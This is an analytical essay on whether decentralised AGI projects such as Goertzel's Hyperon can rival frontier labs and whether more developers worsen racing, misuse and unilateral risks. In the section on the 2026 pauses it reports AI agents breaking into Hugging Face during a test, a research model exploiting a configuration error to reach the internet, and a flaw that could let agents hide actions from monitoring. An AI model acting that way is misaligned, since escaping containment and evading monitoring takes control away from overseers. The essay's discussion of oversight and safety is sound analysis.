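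A leader could also use its AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI says Astra is the first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI also used a model to help design its own AI chip, Jalapeño, Brockman told Stratechery. A month before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep looking for improvements instead of studying those it had already found. They later discovered that many of the improvements were on their own list, but they would never have had time to make them. Engineers still chose the task and had software to verify the results, so this falls short of a model designing its successor alone.

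If automated research makes progress faster, a lag measured in months becomes a poor guide to the gap in ability between systems. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's AI makes research five times as fast. Four months of research now produces as much progress as 20 months did before, so the follower could stay exactly four months behind while the gap in ability grew.

Published scores can also understate a company's lead if it has a better system than the one it sells. The AGI Society notes that, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and OpenAI used Astra only to check the proof. Mathematicians had not yet examined the result independently.

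### Frequent changes of leader

So far, no company has kept the lead for long. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam counts 14 changes of the top-ranked model in 12 months. In late 2025, the lead changed four times in four weeks. Naam adds that no company has shown it can turn a lead into faster progress, which is what a permanent lead would require. A company can also recover after falling behind. Gil Luria, an analyst who spoke to Roytburg, thinks Astra made OpenAI the leader again after about a year.

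This is good evidence that no single company has won, but much weaker evidence that the race is open to everyone, because all 14 changes were among the same four companies. The evidence also comes from a period when AI did less of the research than it does now. A leader may also choose to slow down. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

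Open models seem to offer outsiders more hope. Naam puts the best of them about three months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI has estimated about four. Dash (2026) puts the lag at about six months and calls it "frontier minus six". The estimates differ partly because the lag depends on which models and abilities one compares, but they all suggest it is short.

Dash misleadingly describes the models that keep pace as non-commercial. Naam says Chinese companies made most of them, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. Such developers can pay for large training runs and have chosen to publish the resulting models. A short lag for their models therefore shows that several companies are close to the leader, not that a network of volunteers is. The best model that separate parties have trained together is roughly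 as good as one that Meta released in 2023, so on that comparison such collaborations are years behind.

Volunteers can start from a company's open model instead of training their own, so they too may be only a few months behind the frontier. This works only as long as someone keeps publishing new open models. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that the makers of open models will eventually stop chasing the frontier and specialise in things that businesses need. One possible reason is that their revenue won't cover the growing cost of research. If they do stop, the lag could lengthen quite suddenly, with no warning in past measurements.

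### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, this means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and competition would drive the price down until neither firm recovered what it had spent on its factory.

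The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI resembles a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap. A popular model also gives its owner more user data, which the owner can use to improve the model and attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training the best model is expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. One reason is that compute has diminishing returns. If a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). Many customers would accept that for a lower price, though a small difference in average error may matter a great deal on the hardest tasks.

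Matching the leader also gets cheaper over time because methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a follower who waits six months needs about 42% less. That saving is useful, but more than half of the bill remains. To match the leader really cheaply, the follower must also accept a slightly worse model, find cheaper chips, or learn from the leader's published work and its model's answers.

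Fast following also doesn't quite refute the textbook definition, because two firms that each train a model still spend more in total than one would, even if the second spends much less than the first. Goldstein and Salib show, however, that the second firm may still find it worthwhile to enter the market, which is what customers care about.

They think user data has become less important too. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, so progress depends on how many good practice environments engineers can build. A company with few users can therefore still improve its models quickly. This is promising for decentralised projects because volunteers could write practice environments much as they write other software, though they would still need compute to use them.

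The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, summarises his view that language models lack the features that lock people into an operating system, so switching between them can stay almost free. People are reluctant to leave a social network because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, however, reports that businesses building products on large models all complain that switching is expensive. Both could be right, since a person can open another chatbot in seconds while a bank may have to rewrite and retest hundreds of programs.

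None of this makes the race open at every layer. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their claim. They also describe a possible future in which AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly but are still immensely powerful. Competition can keep prices low even if poorer developers still cannot join.

### Goertzel's bet on a better design

Goertzel accepts that he won't outspend the large companies. He is betting that their design is wrong, and that a better one would need much less compute. He told Shapira that language models are poor at several things an AGI must do, such as checking their reasoning against reality, remembering past events and creating something really new. He thinks companies neglect creativity because they can make plenty of money without it.

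Goertzel's most fundamental complaint is that developers train a model and then freeze it. They do so partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on something new overwrites what it learned before. A person's brain keeps changing as it works, and Goertzel believes an AGI will have to do the same.

Hyperon, Goertzel's main project, is an open-source framework for combining different kinds of AI. A neural network can recognise patterns while other programs reason from uncertain premises, or evolve new programs by making variations and keeping those that work best. They share a store of knowledge called AtomSpace, which records facts and the relations between them. If the neural network matches a patient's symptoms to a disease, for instance, a reasoning program could compare that with everything in the store and calculate how likely the diagnosis is to be right.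 He says his team spent three years making the framework run at large scale. It now basically works, and they have begun to move decades of earlier prototypes onto it.

Predictive coding is his proposed replacement for backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network. Backpropagation measures the error in the network's final output and works backwards through every layer to calculate how much each weight contributed. In predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and its weights change in response to its own mistakes. If xₗ is the activity of layer l, Wₗ is the set of weights leading into it and f is a simple function, the error at that layer is

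εₗ = xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₋₁).

Training on one example goes roughly like this:

1. Fix the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer.
2. Adjust the activity of the layers in between until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible.
3. Change each layer's weights slightly to reduce the error that remains there.

Each change needs information only from neighbouring layers. Goertzel hopes this will let a network keep learning while people use it, and his team has built a set of tools, called FabricPC, to do this. But local changes can still overwrite old knowledge, so he would have to show that his networks forget less. The second step also takes many rounds of calculation for each example, which can make predictive coding slower than backpropagation on ordinary chips. Goertzel acknowledges that researchers have not yet tried the method at large scale.

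He is most excited about OmegaClaw, an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer and the internet. His colleague Patrick Hammer wrote it in a couple of hundred lines of Hyperon's programming language, which makes it easy for the agent to alter its own code. It keeps a lasting record in AtomSpace of what it did, why, and what each user told it. If someone suggests a better way for it to remember things, it will rewrite itself during the conversation. It has sometimes disabled itself doing this, so it now tries changes on a copy first.

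Goertzel says OmegaClaw remembers and reasons better than similar agents and shows more ability than he thought he had built into it, but this is only his impression. He concedes that the improvement may not show up on benchmarks, but says ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it came out either. The comparison is weak because enough people tried ChatGPT to overload OpenAI's login system, and they could judge it for themselves without benchmarks. To support his claim, OmegaClaw would need either good scores or a similar number of satisfied users.

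OmegaClaw is also poor evidence that Goertzel's design needs less compute. He admits that it is "piggybacking on LLMs" (large language models), which other developers trained at great expense. He plans to apply predictive coding first to the later stages of training an existing model. This may be a sensible way for a project with little money to start, but part of the saving comes from other developers' spending. He also told Shapira that his projects need a lot more compute.

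The largest decentralised runs use roughly a thousandth of a frontier model's compute, so he needs a design about a thousand times as efficient for them to compete. If methods across the industry improve threefold each year, such a design would be more than six years ahead of everyone else's. That is possible, but his record is a reason for caution. In about 2007 he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He now says that humanity didn't really try, which is fair, but it means the prediction was never tested.

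Like Goertzel, Naam thinks scale won't be enough. He expects superintelligence to require new algorithms, though he doesn't think it is near. Goertzel cites about 600,000 lines of code that leaked from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as evidence that companies already surround their language models with a great deal of other software. But this also means large companies can add memory and reasoning to their models without adopting Goertzel's design.

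Astra's results make Goertzel's bet look worse, because fixed weights are clearly less of a handicap than he suggests. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt, and he thinks notes have worked surprisingly well. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, and needed fewer actions than most people. Goertzel could still be right about AGI, because a few hours of play are much simpler than years of continual learning.

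### Whether large companies could copy it

Suppose Goertzel publishes a design a thousand times as efficient as today's. His network can then match large companies with a thousand times as much compute. But if one of those companies downloads the code and runs it in its own data centres, it gets the same thousandfold improvement and is as far ahead as before.

Forward Future makes a more general version of this argument. AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so the profits tend to go to whoever owns the scarce resources needed to use them, such as compute and chips, and not necessarily to their inventors. An open-source licence wouldn't help much. It can require anyone who distributes altered code to publish the changes, but a company could keep its version private or write its own software based on the same idea.

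Goertzel's network might keep its lead for a while, because large companies have little reason to study an unproven design and might need months to rebuild their systems around it. The richest company doesn't always exploit an idea first. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then far smaller, used it to build ChatGPT. The same example shows that an inventor may gain little from publishing first.

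A live network would still have experience that nobody could copy from its code. But ChatGPT already has about a billion users. If OpenAI let its own copy of the new design learn from even a fraction of their conversations, the copy could soon have more experience than the original.

The best reply is that a decentralised project doesn't have to stay ahead. Its purpose is to prevent a few people from controlling AGI, and if a company copies an open design, everyone else still has that design. The company would have more copies of the AGI, perhaps a thousand for each one the network could run, but others would have it too. This is a reasonable argument for publishing, but it doesn't support Goertzel's stronger claim that he will build AGI first and be able to shape what it becomes.

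### Control after rivals catch up

A leader may keep its power even after others have equally good AI. Brookings describes how today's large internet platforms called for openness while they were growing and restricted it once they were dominant. By then they controlled data and distribution, and their users found it harder to leave.

AI companies could do the same. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that it is hard to make money by selling access to models, because the models are similar and customers can switch easily. Companies may therefore try to lock customers in by building more of the products around their models. Suppose a hospital could save $20,000 a year by moving to a rival's AI but would have to spend $100,000 rebuilding its records system and retraining its staff. Recovering the cost would take five years, and by then both models would be obsolete.

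Astra scored much higher in ARC Prize's testing when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests, and that reasoning is in a form outsiders can't read. A business that relied on this feature for a long project might have to start again if it switched to another company's model. It could reduce the problem by having the model keep notes in ordinary language, but notes alone were much less effective on ARC-AGI-3.

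An equally capable alternative that arrives four months late still limits some kinds of power, because most customers whom a company treats badly can wait for it.

Brockman expects the abilities of frontier models to spread beyond a few laboratories eventually, and thinks it important that they do. In cybersecurity, he wants to use the time before they spread to give defenders a head start. OpenAI accordingly let only a small group of trusted testers use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. This may be wise, but it lets one company decide, for some months, which organisations can best protect themselves.

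The protection fails if the leader can do something irreversible during the delay. Rivals who catch up after four months would have eight months to respond if the leader needs a year to build an army of robots, but they would be far too late if it needs only a week to disable another country's defences. On Goertzel's timetable, something far more capable would follow human-level AGI within six to twelve months, so a rival four months behind would reach human-level AGI when the leader was a third to two thirds of the way to the next stage.

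## Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

Premise 4 is that spreading the ability to build AGI does not create a worse danger than concentrating it. One objection is that every new competitor gives the others another reason to skip safety work and finish sooner. A decentralised project could then make AGI more dangerous even if nobody in it wanted to do harm.

### A model of the race

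Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, express this worry as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AGI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

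A team gets a payoff of 1 for building a safe AGI, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AGI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The second team then reasons as follows:

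1. The leader has chosen safety s, so overtaking it means choosing a safety level just below s − D.
2. If the second team overtakes, its expected payoff is about s − D.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. For example, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 when enmity is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

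The number of teams matters because the leader's lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with the mean lead chooses a safety level of about 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

These two figures illustrate the result but are not the expected risk, because leads vary and a lead bigger than e adds no further safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster under the paper's formula is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

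Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. The table applies the paper's formulas to all three situations, with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 1, abandoning every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. When µ is 5, it helps a fifth as much as that move.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
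|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. They can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and five teams are unlikely all to be weak, so a strong and careful team will probably win. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut safety a little to win.

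This exception is relevant to Goertzel, who thinks AGI depends on finding a better design. If he is right, a team may gain little by cutting corners, which would mean µ is high. But he also favours public code, which lets rivals see how far a project has got. When teams can see each other's capability, five teams are again more dangerous than two, even with µ at 5.

### Sharing results and benefits

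Advocates of decentralisation can reply that the danger depends on enmity between teams as well as on their number. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Teams in a decentralised network could do all of these. A team that owns part of its rivals' work, and may use whatever they build, loses little by coming second.

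If sharing reduced enmity from 1/2 to 1/6, a leader with the mean lead among five teams would choose complete safety, because that lead (1/6) divided by the enmity (1/6) is 1. The chance of disaster over all possible leads would be 33%, lower than the 42% for two teams with an enmity of 1/2. Five teams become as safe as those two at an enmity of about 0.22, so the advocates' argument requires sharing to cut enmity by somewhat more than half. Two teams with an enmity of 1/6 would still be safer than five, with a 16% chance of disaster.

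However, sharing also shrinks the lead, because teams that publish their methods become more alike. Safety depends on the ratio of the lead (D) to enmity (e), so if sharing halves both, safety does not change. If sharing cuts enmity to 1/6 but also halves every gap in capability, the risk with five teams is 54%, which is lower than the original 67% but higher than the risk with two hostile teams. If sharing makes the top two teams exactly equal, the leader has no lead to give up for safety, and the model predicts no precautions at any enmity above zero.

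The effect of sharing therefore depends on what the teams share. A stake in a rival's profits lowers enmity without making the teams more equally capable, while publishing a training method may lower enmity and also narrow the gap in capability. On this model, the safest arrangement is to share profits and keep techniques private, which is roughly the opposite of what open-source developers do.

The number of developers can also differ from the number of competitors. Ten thousand people who train one model together are a single team, because they aren't racing one another. Their network adds one competitor to the outside race, and only the top two competitors affect how much safety the leader chooses. A network several years behind would therefore have little effect on the leader's caution, but it would start to matter once it came close to winning, as Goertzel hopes it will.

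### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for premise 4 is the concentration of power. Only accidents count as disasters in the model, so an AGI that works exactly as a dictator intended counts as a success. The model can show that merging five teams into two lowers the risk of an accident, but not whether the lower risk is worth the extra concentration of power.

The model also assumes that the first AGI decides everything, that teams choose their safety level once, and that all teams have the same level of enmity towards one another. Real companies release many AI models, and customers may abandon a company whose products misbehave. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, pointed out that developers may need some safety measures just to make a system work well, in which case precautions needn't slow them down. Another commenter suggested adding a government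 regulator, which the model lacks.

The figures are arbitrary, since nobody knows how to measure enmity between AI developers. The assumption of independent capabilities is also doubtful, because many developers build on the same published AI models. The race model is more useful for showing which changes have opposing effects on the risk than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

### The pauses of 2026

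OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in 2026, which gives some evidence of how leading developers behave in a close race. OpenAI acted first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor its models more closely. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

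In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

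The pause didn't settle whether the systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had conducted a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

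Between OpenAI's two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of an employee.
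2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak then for researchers to study how a dangerous one behaves. Researchers can study this in current models, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

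ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly supported the call for a slowdown. Governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the writer Alberto, quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing's description of the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

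On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January as a precaution, not in response to an incident, and would extend the delay if its safety work was unfinished.

Six weeks is a long time in this race, since Naam's count of 14 changes of leader in 12 months means that an AI model kept first place for an average of 26 days. The simple model predicts that companies with such short leads will take few precautions, so the delay is some evidence that the simple model is too pessimistic. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two improved models on 9 November, so it was still competing while it waited. Rivals may also use a pause to catch up. During OpenAI's first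 pause, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

China is a harder problem for Amodei's plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In the model, such restrictions increase the lead, D, which lets the leader spend more time on safety. But they may also increase enmity, e, as Beijing's response suggests. If enmity grows as fast as the lead, the leader has no more time for safety than before.

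### Who benefits from a slower pace

Goertzel (2026) replied to Amodei's essay two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He agrees that the risks are real and that developers are proceeding without enough care, but he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He thinks everyone has both selfish and public-spirited motives and tells a story about themselves that makes the two seem more consistent than they are, so he doesn't accuse Amodei of simply lying.

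Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

A uniform slowdown would indeed help the leader by lengthening its lead, whereas Goertzel's dial would shorten it. In the racing model, however, a longer lead also makes the leader safer, so Amodei's proposal could serve Anthropic's interests and still reduce the danger. Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to have someone else set the pace than to reject a slowdown.

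Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or modest training budgets. Such rules would help a small decentralised project. They would also shrink the front-runner's lead, and the project would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

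Goertzel's own theory supports part of the case against racing. He argues that evil arises when a mind or an organisation loses its balance between protecting itself and growing beyond itself, usually because of a struggle over limited resources. A network competing for scarce chips would be under the same strain as a company. He admits that grandiosity and self-protection have affected him too, and he concludes that the lesson is less about getting AGI into the right hands. That is hard to reconcile with his wish to reach AGI first, although he could reply that a network with no owner would not put AGI in anyone's hands.

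Delay also has a downside. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Goertzel told Shapira that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. If he is right, each year of waiting carries its own risk of catastrophe, which the benefits of a slowdown would have to outweigh.

### Whether a network could pause

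Each decentralised training run so far had an organiser that could easily have paused it. Covenant AI could have stopped accepting updates, and Pluralis could have switched off its own machines. Pausing would become difficult if a network got rid of its organiser.

In the network Kryś and colleagues describe, machines would assign tasks among themselves, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs and admit newcomers without anyone's approval. If a machine failed, the others would reorganise and carry on. This would make training reliable, but the network would also carry on in the same way if a contributor left in protest.

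A partial pause would still slow development. If 90% of contributors stopped for six weeks, the other 10% would do only about four days' worth of the network's usual work. But activity might not stay that low for long. If the network divided a fixed reward among whoever was working, each remaining contributor would earn ten times as much, which would give newcomers a good reason to join.

How easily training can be paused also depends on how the network divides its model. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy, so a few of them could have continued from the latest version if the others had stopped. If each machine holds only one stage of a model, training stops when all the machines holding any one stage withdraw. This makes a pause easier, but it also lets a small group stop everyone else's work.

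A decentralised project would also have difficulty stopping quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to stop suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Thousands of contributors in different time zones couldn't hold a vote in that time. They could authorise several independent groups to stop training immediately and require a majority vote to keep it stopped, but they would have to agree on this before an emergency and build it into the software.

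Openness gives a decentralised network one advantage over companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A network that publishes its code, data and successive versions of its model has much less to hide. Outsiders might therefore notice a problem sooner, although that would not give them the power to stop the training.

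Contributors' motives would probably matter too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep new DNA research from outpacing safety measures, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. It argues that scientific rivals sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. A network of unpaid researchers might behave more like the scientists, while one that paid its contributors would have some of Boeing's incentives.

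### Laws that reach a network

By November, Amodei wanted laws as well as voluntary restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar thought this too weak, and he and Senator Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

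Both approaches need someone who can obey the law. In a network without an organiser, a regulator would have to deal with individual contributors or with the companies that supply their chips and cloud computing.

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are easy to find and have few owners. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of compute, because this is a rough guide to how capable a model is. Kryś and colleagues argue that training across many sites could weaken this approach in three ways:

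- A developer could divide a large run among several cloud companies so that no single part looked large enough to attract attention.
- More people could build and own capable models, especially by improving existing ones.
- If the machines co-ordinated themselves, there might be no obvious person or place for a shutdown order to reach.

Governments keep some control over open models because running them at scale takes large data centres. A network that could both train and run models on scattered machines would remove much of that control. Kryś and colleagues note that developers of decentralised AI had recognised the lack of an off-switch but had no clear solution in 2025.

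Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, monitor large workloads and share information with one another. Chips could contain features that help detect a divided training run. Export controls could cover the equipment that connects chips within a machine and the speed at which chips can access their memory. Because some powerful AI may spread despite these controls, Kryś and colleagues also support research into how society can withstand it. Work on most of the technical measures was still at an early stage.

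They want regulators to ask how much risk decentralised training adds beyond what people could already do by other means, and they don't conclude that governments should suppress it. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time, governments may not need to intervene. The benefits of decentralised training could include using private data that never leaves its owner and making people less dependent on a few companies.

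Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is more reassuring. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments can still monitor them by tracking chip purchases. The article uses "decentralized" mainly for companies that train across their own data centres, and its argument is most convincing for those companies.

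Volunteers who rent machines would be visible for a similar reason. Covenant AI's network would need more than 100,000 chips for a run of frontier size, and cloud companies would notice if that many were rented. But they might not know that the customers were all working on the same model unless they compared records.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason this could change, because it could let developers spread more of the work across small sites that are harder to find. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in the same article that nobody yet understood this kind of training well enough to predict its effect.

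The most practical ways of supervising a decentralised network all depend on the few companies that make the chips and own the data centres. Governments that used those companies to enforce safety rules could stop a reckless training run, but they could also shut down a careful one that they disliked.

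## Misuse and runaway systems when access is wide

A race between developers can end in an accident. Wide access to powerful AI adds two more dangers: some people may use it to do deliberate harm, and a system that nobody can control could emerge in any of thousands of places. If these two dangers are worse than those of concentrated power, premise 4 is false.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

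Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, because other scientists would have found it too, and warning them not to publish would have meant telling them why. No one could have removed all the glass and metal from the world either. Bostrom expects that a few people would have destroyed many cities.

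The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism makes states co-operate when their vital security is at stake.
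- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Dissuading half of them might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because with some weapons a single user would be enough to cause devastation.

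AI could itself be a black ball, or it could make other dangerous technologies easier to use. In another of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people working for a year could release a pathogen that kills billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in such a world.

Even with only two owners of AGI, the world could be vulnerable, because a technology might give a powerful state a strong reason to attack before its rivals do. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

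Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global government. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. It would also be very useful to anyone planning an AI-enabled coup. Bostrom acknowledges that such measures have very serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them, because the paper is about their potential benefits. An advocate of decentralisation could accept the hypothesis and still reject this remedy, but would then need a different one.

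### The unilateralist's curse

Wide access can be dangerous even if everybody means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if it would be good for everyone, but each may misjudge the consequences. Since it takes only one member to act, the most optimistic one in effect decides for the whole group.

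In their model, the action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each member's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, the probability that a particular member mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V).

The probability that at least one of N members makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

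Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly wanting to act. The chance that at least one member does is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

In one real case, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, thinking they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

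Developers of open models could face the same problem. If ten laboratories have equally dangerous models and nine decide not to publish their weights, the tenth can still release its own publicly.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence first, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also suggest letting one person or institution decide. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, though they prefer that people defer to suitable laws and customs.

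A majority vote would also work well. With the same numbers and five members, the chance of a harmful action is 58% if each member can act alone but only 3% if three must agree. A network that voted on each release could therefore be safer than five companies that decided separately. The advantage disappears if every contributor holds a complete copy of the model, because someone who loses the vote can publish it anyway. Requiring unanimity would prevent most harmful releases, but one overly cautious member could then block a beneficial release.

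The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record does not support the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason not to discourage all independent action. It is less reassuring about actions that could end civilisation, because nobody would survive to record the failure.

### Adding up small risks

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of n actors independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

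P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 1% a year for ten actors, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Adding years raises the probability in the same way as adding actors, so even ten actors would reach about 10% over a decade.

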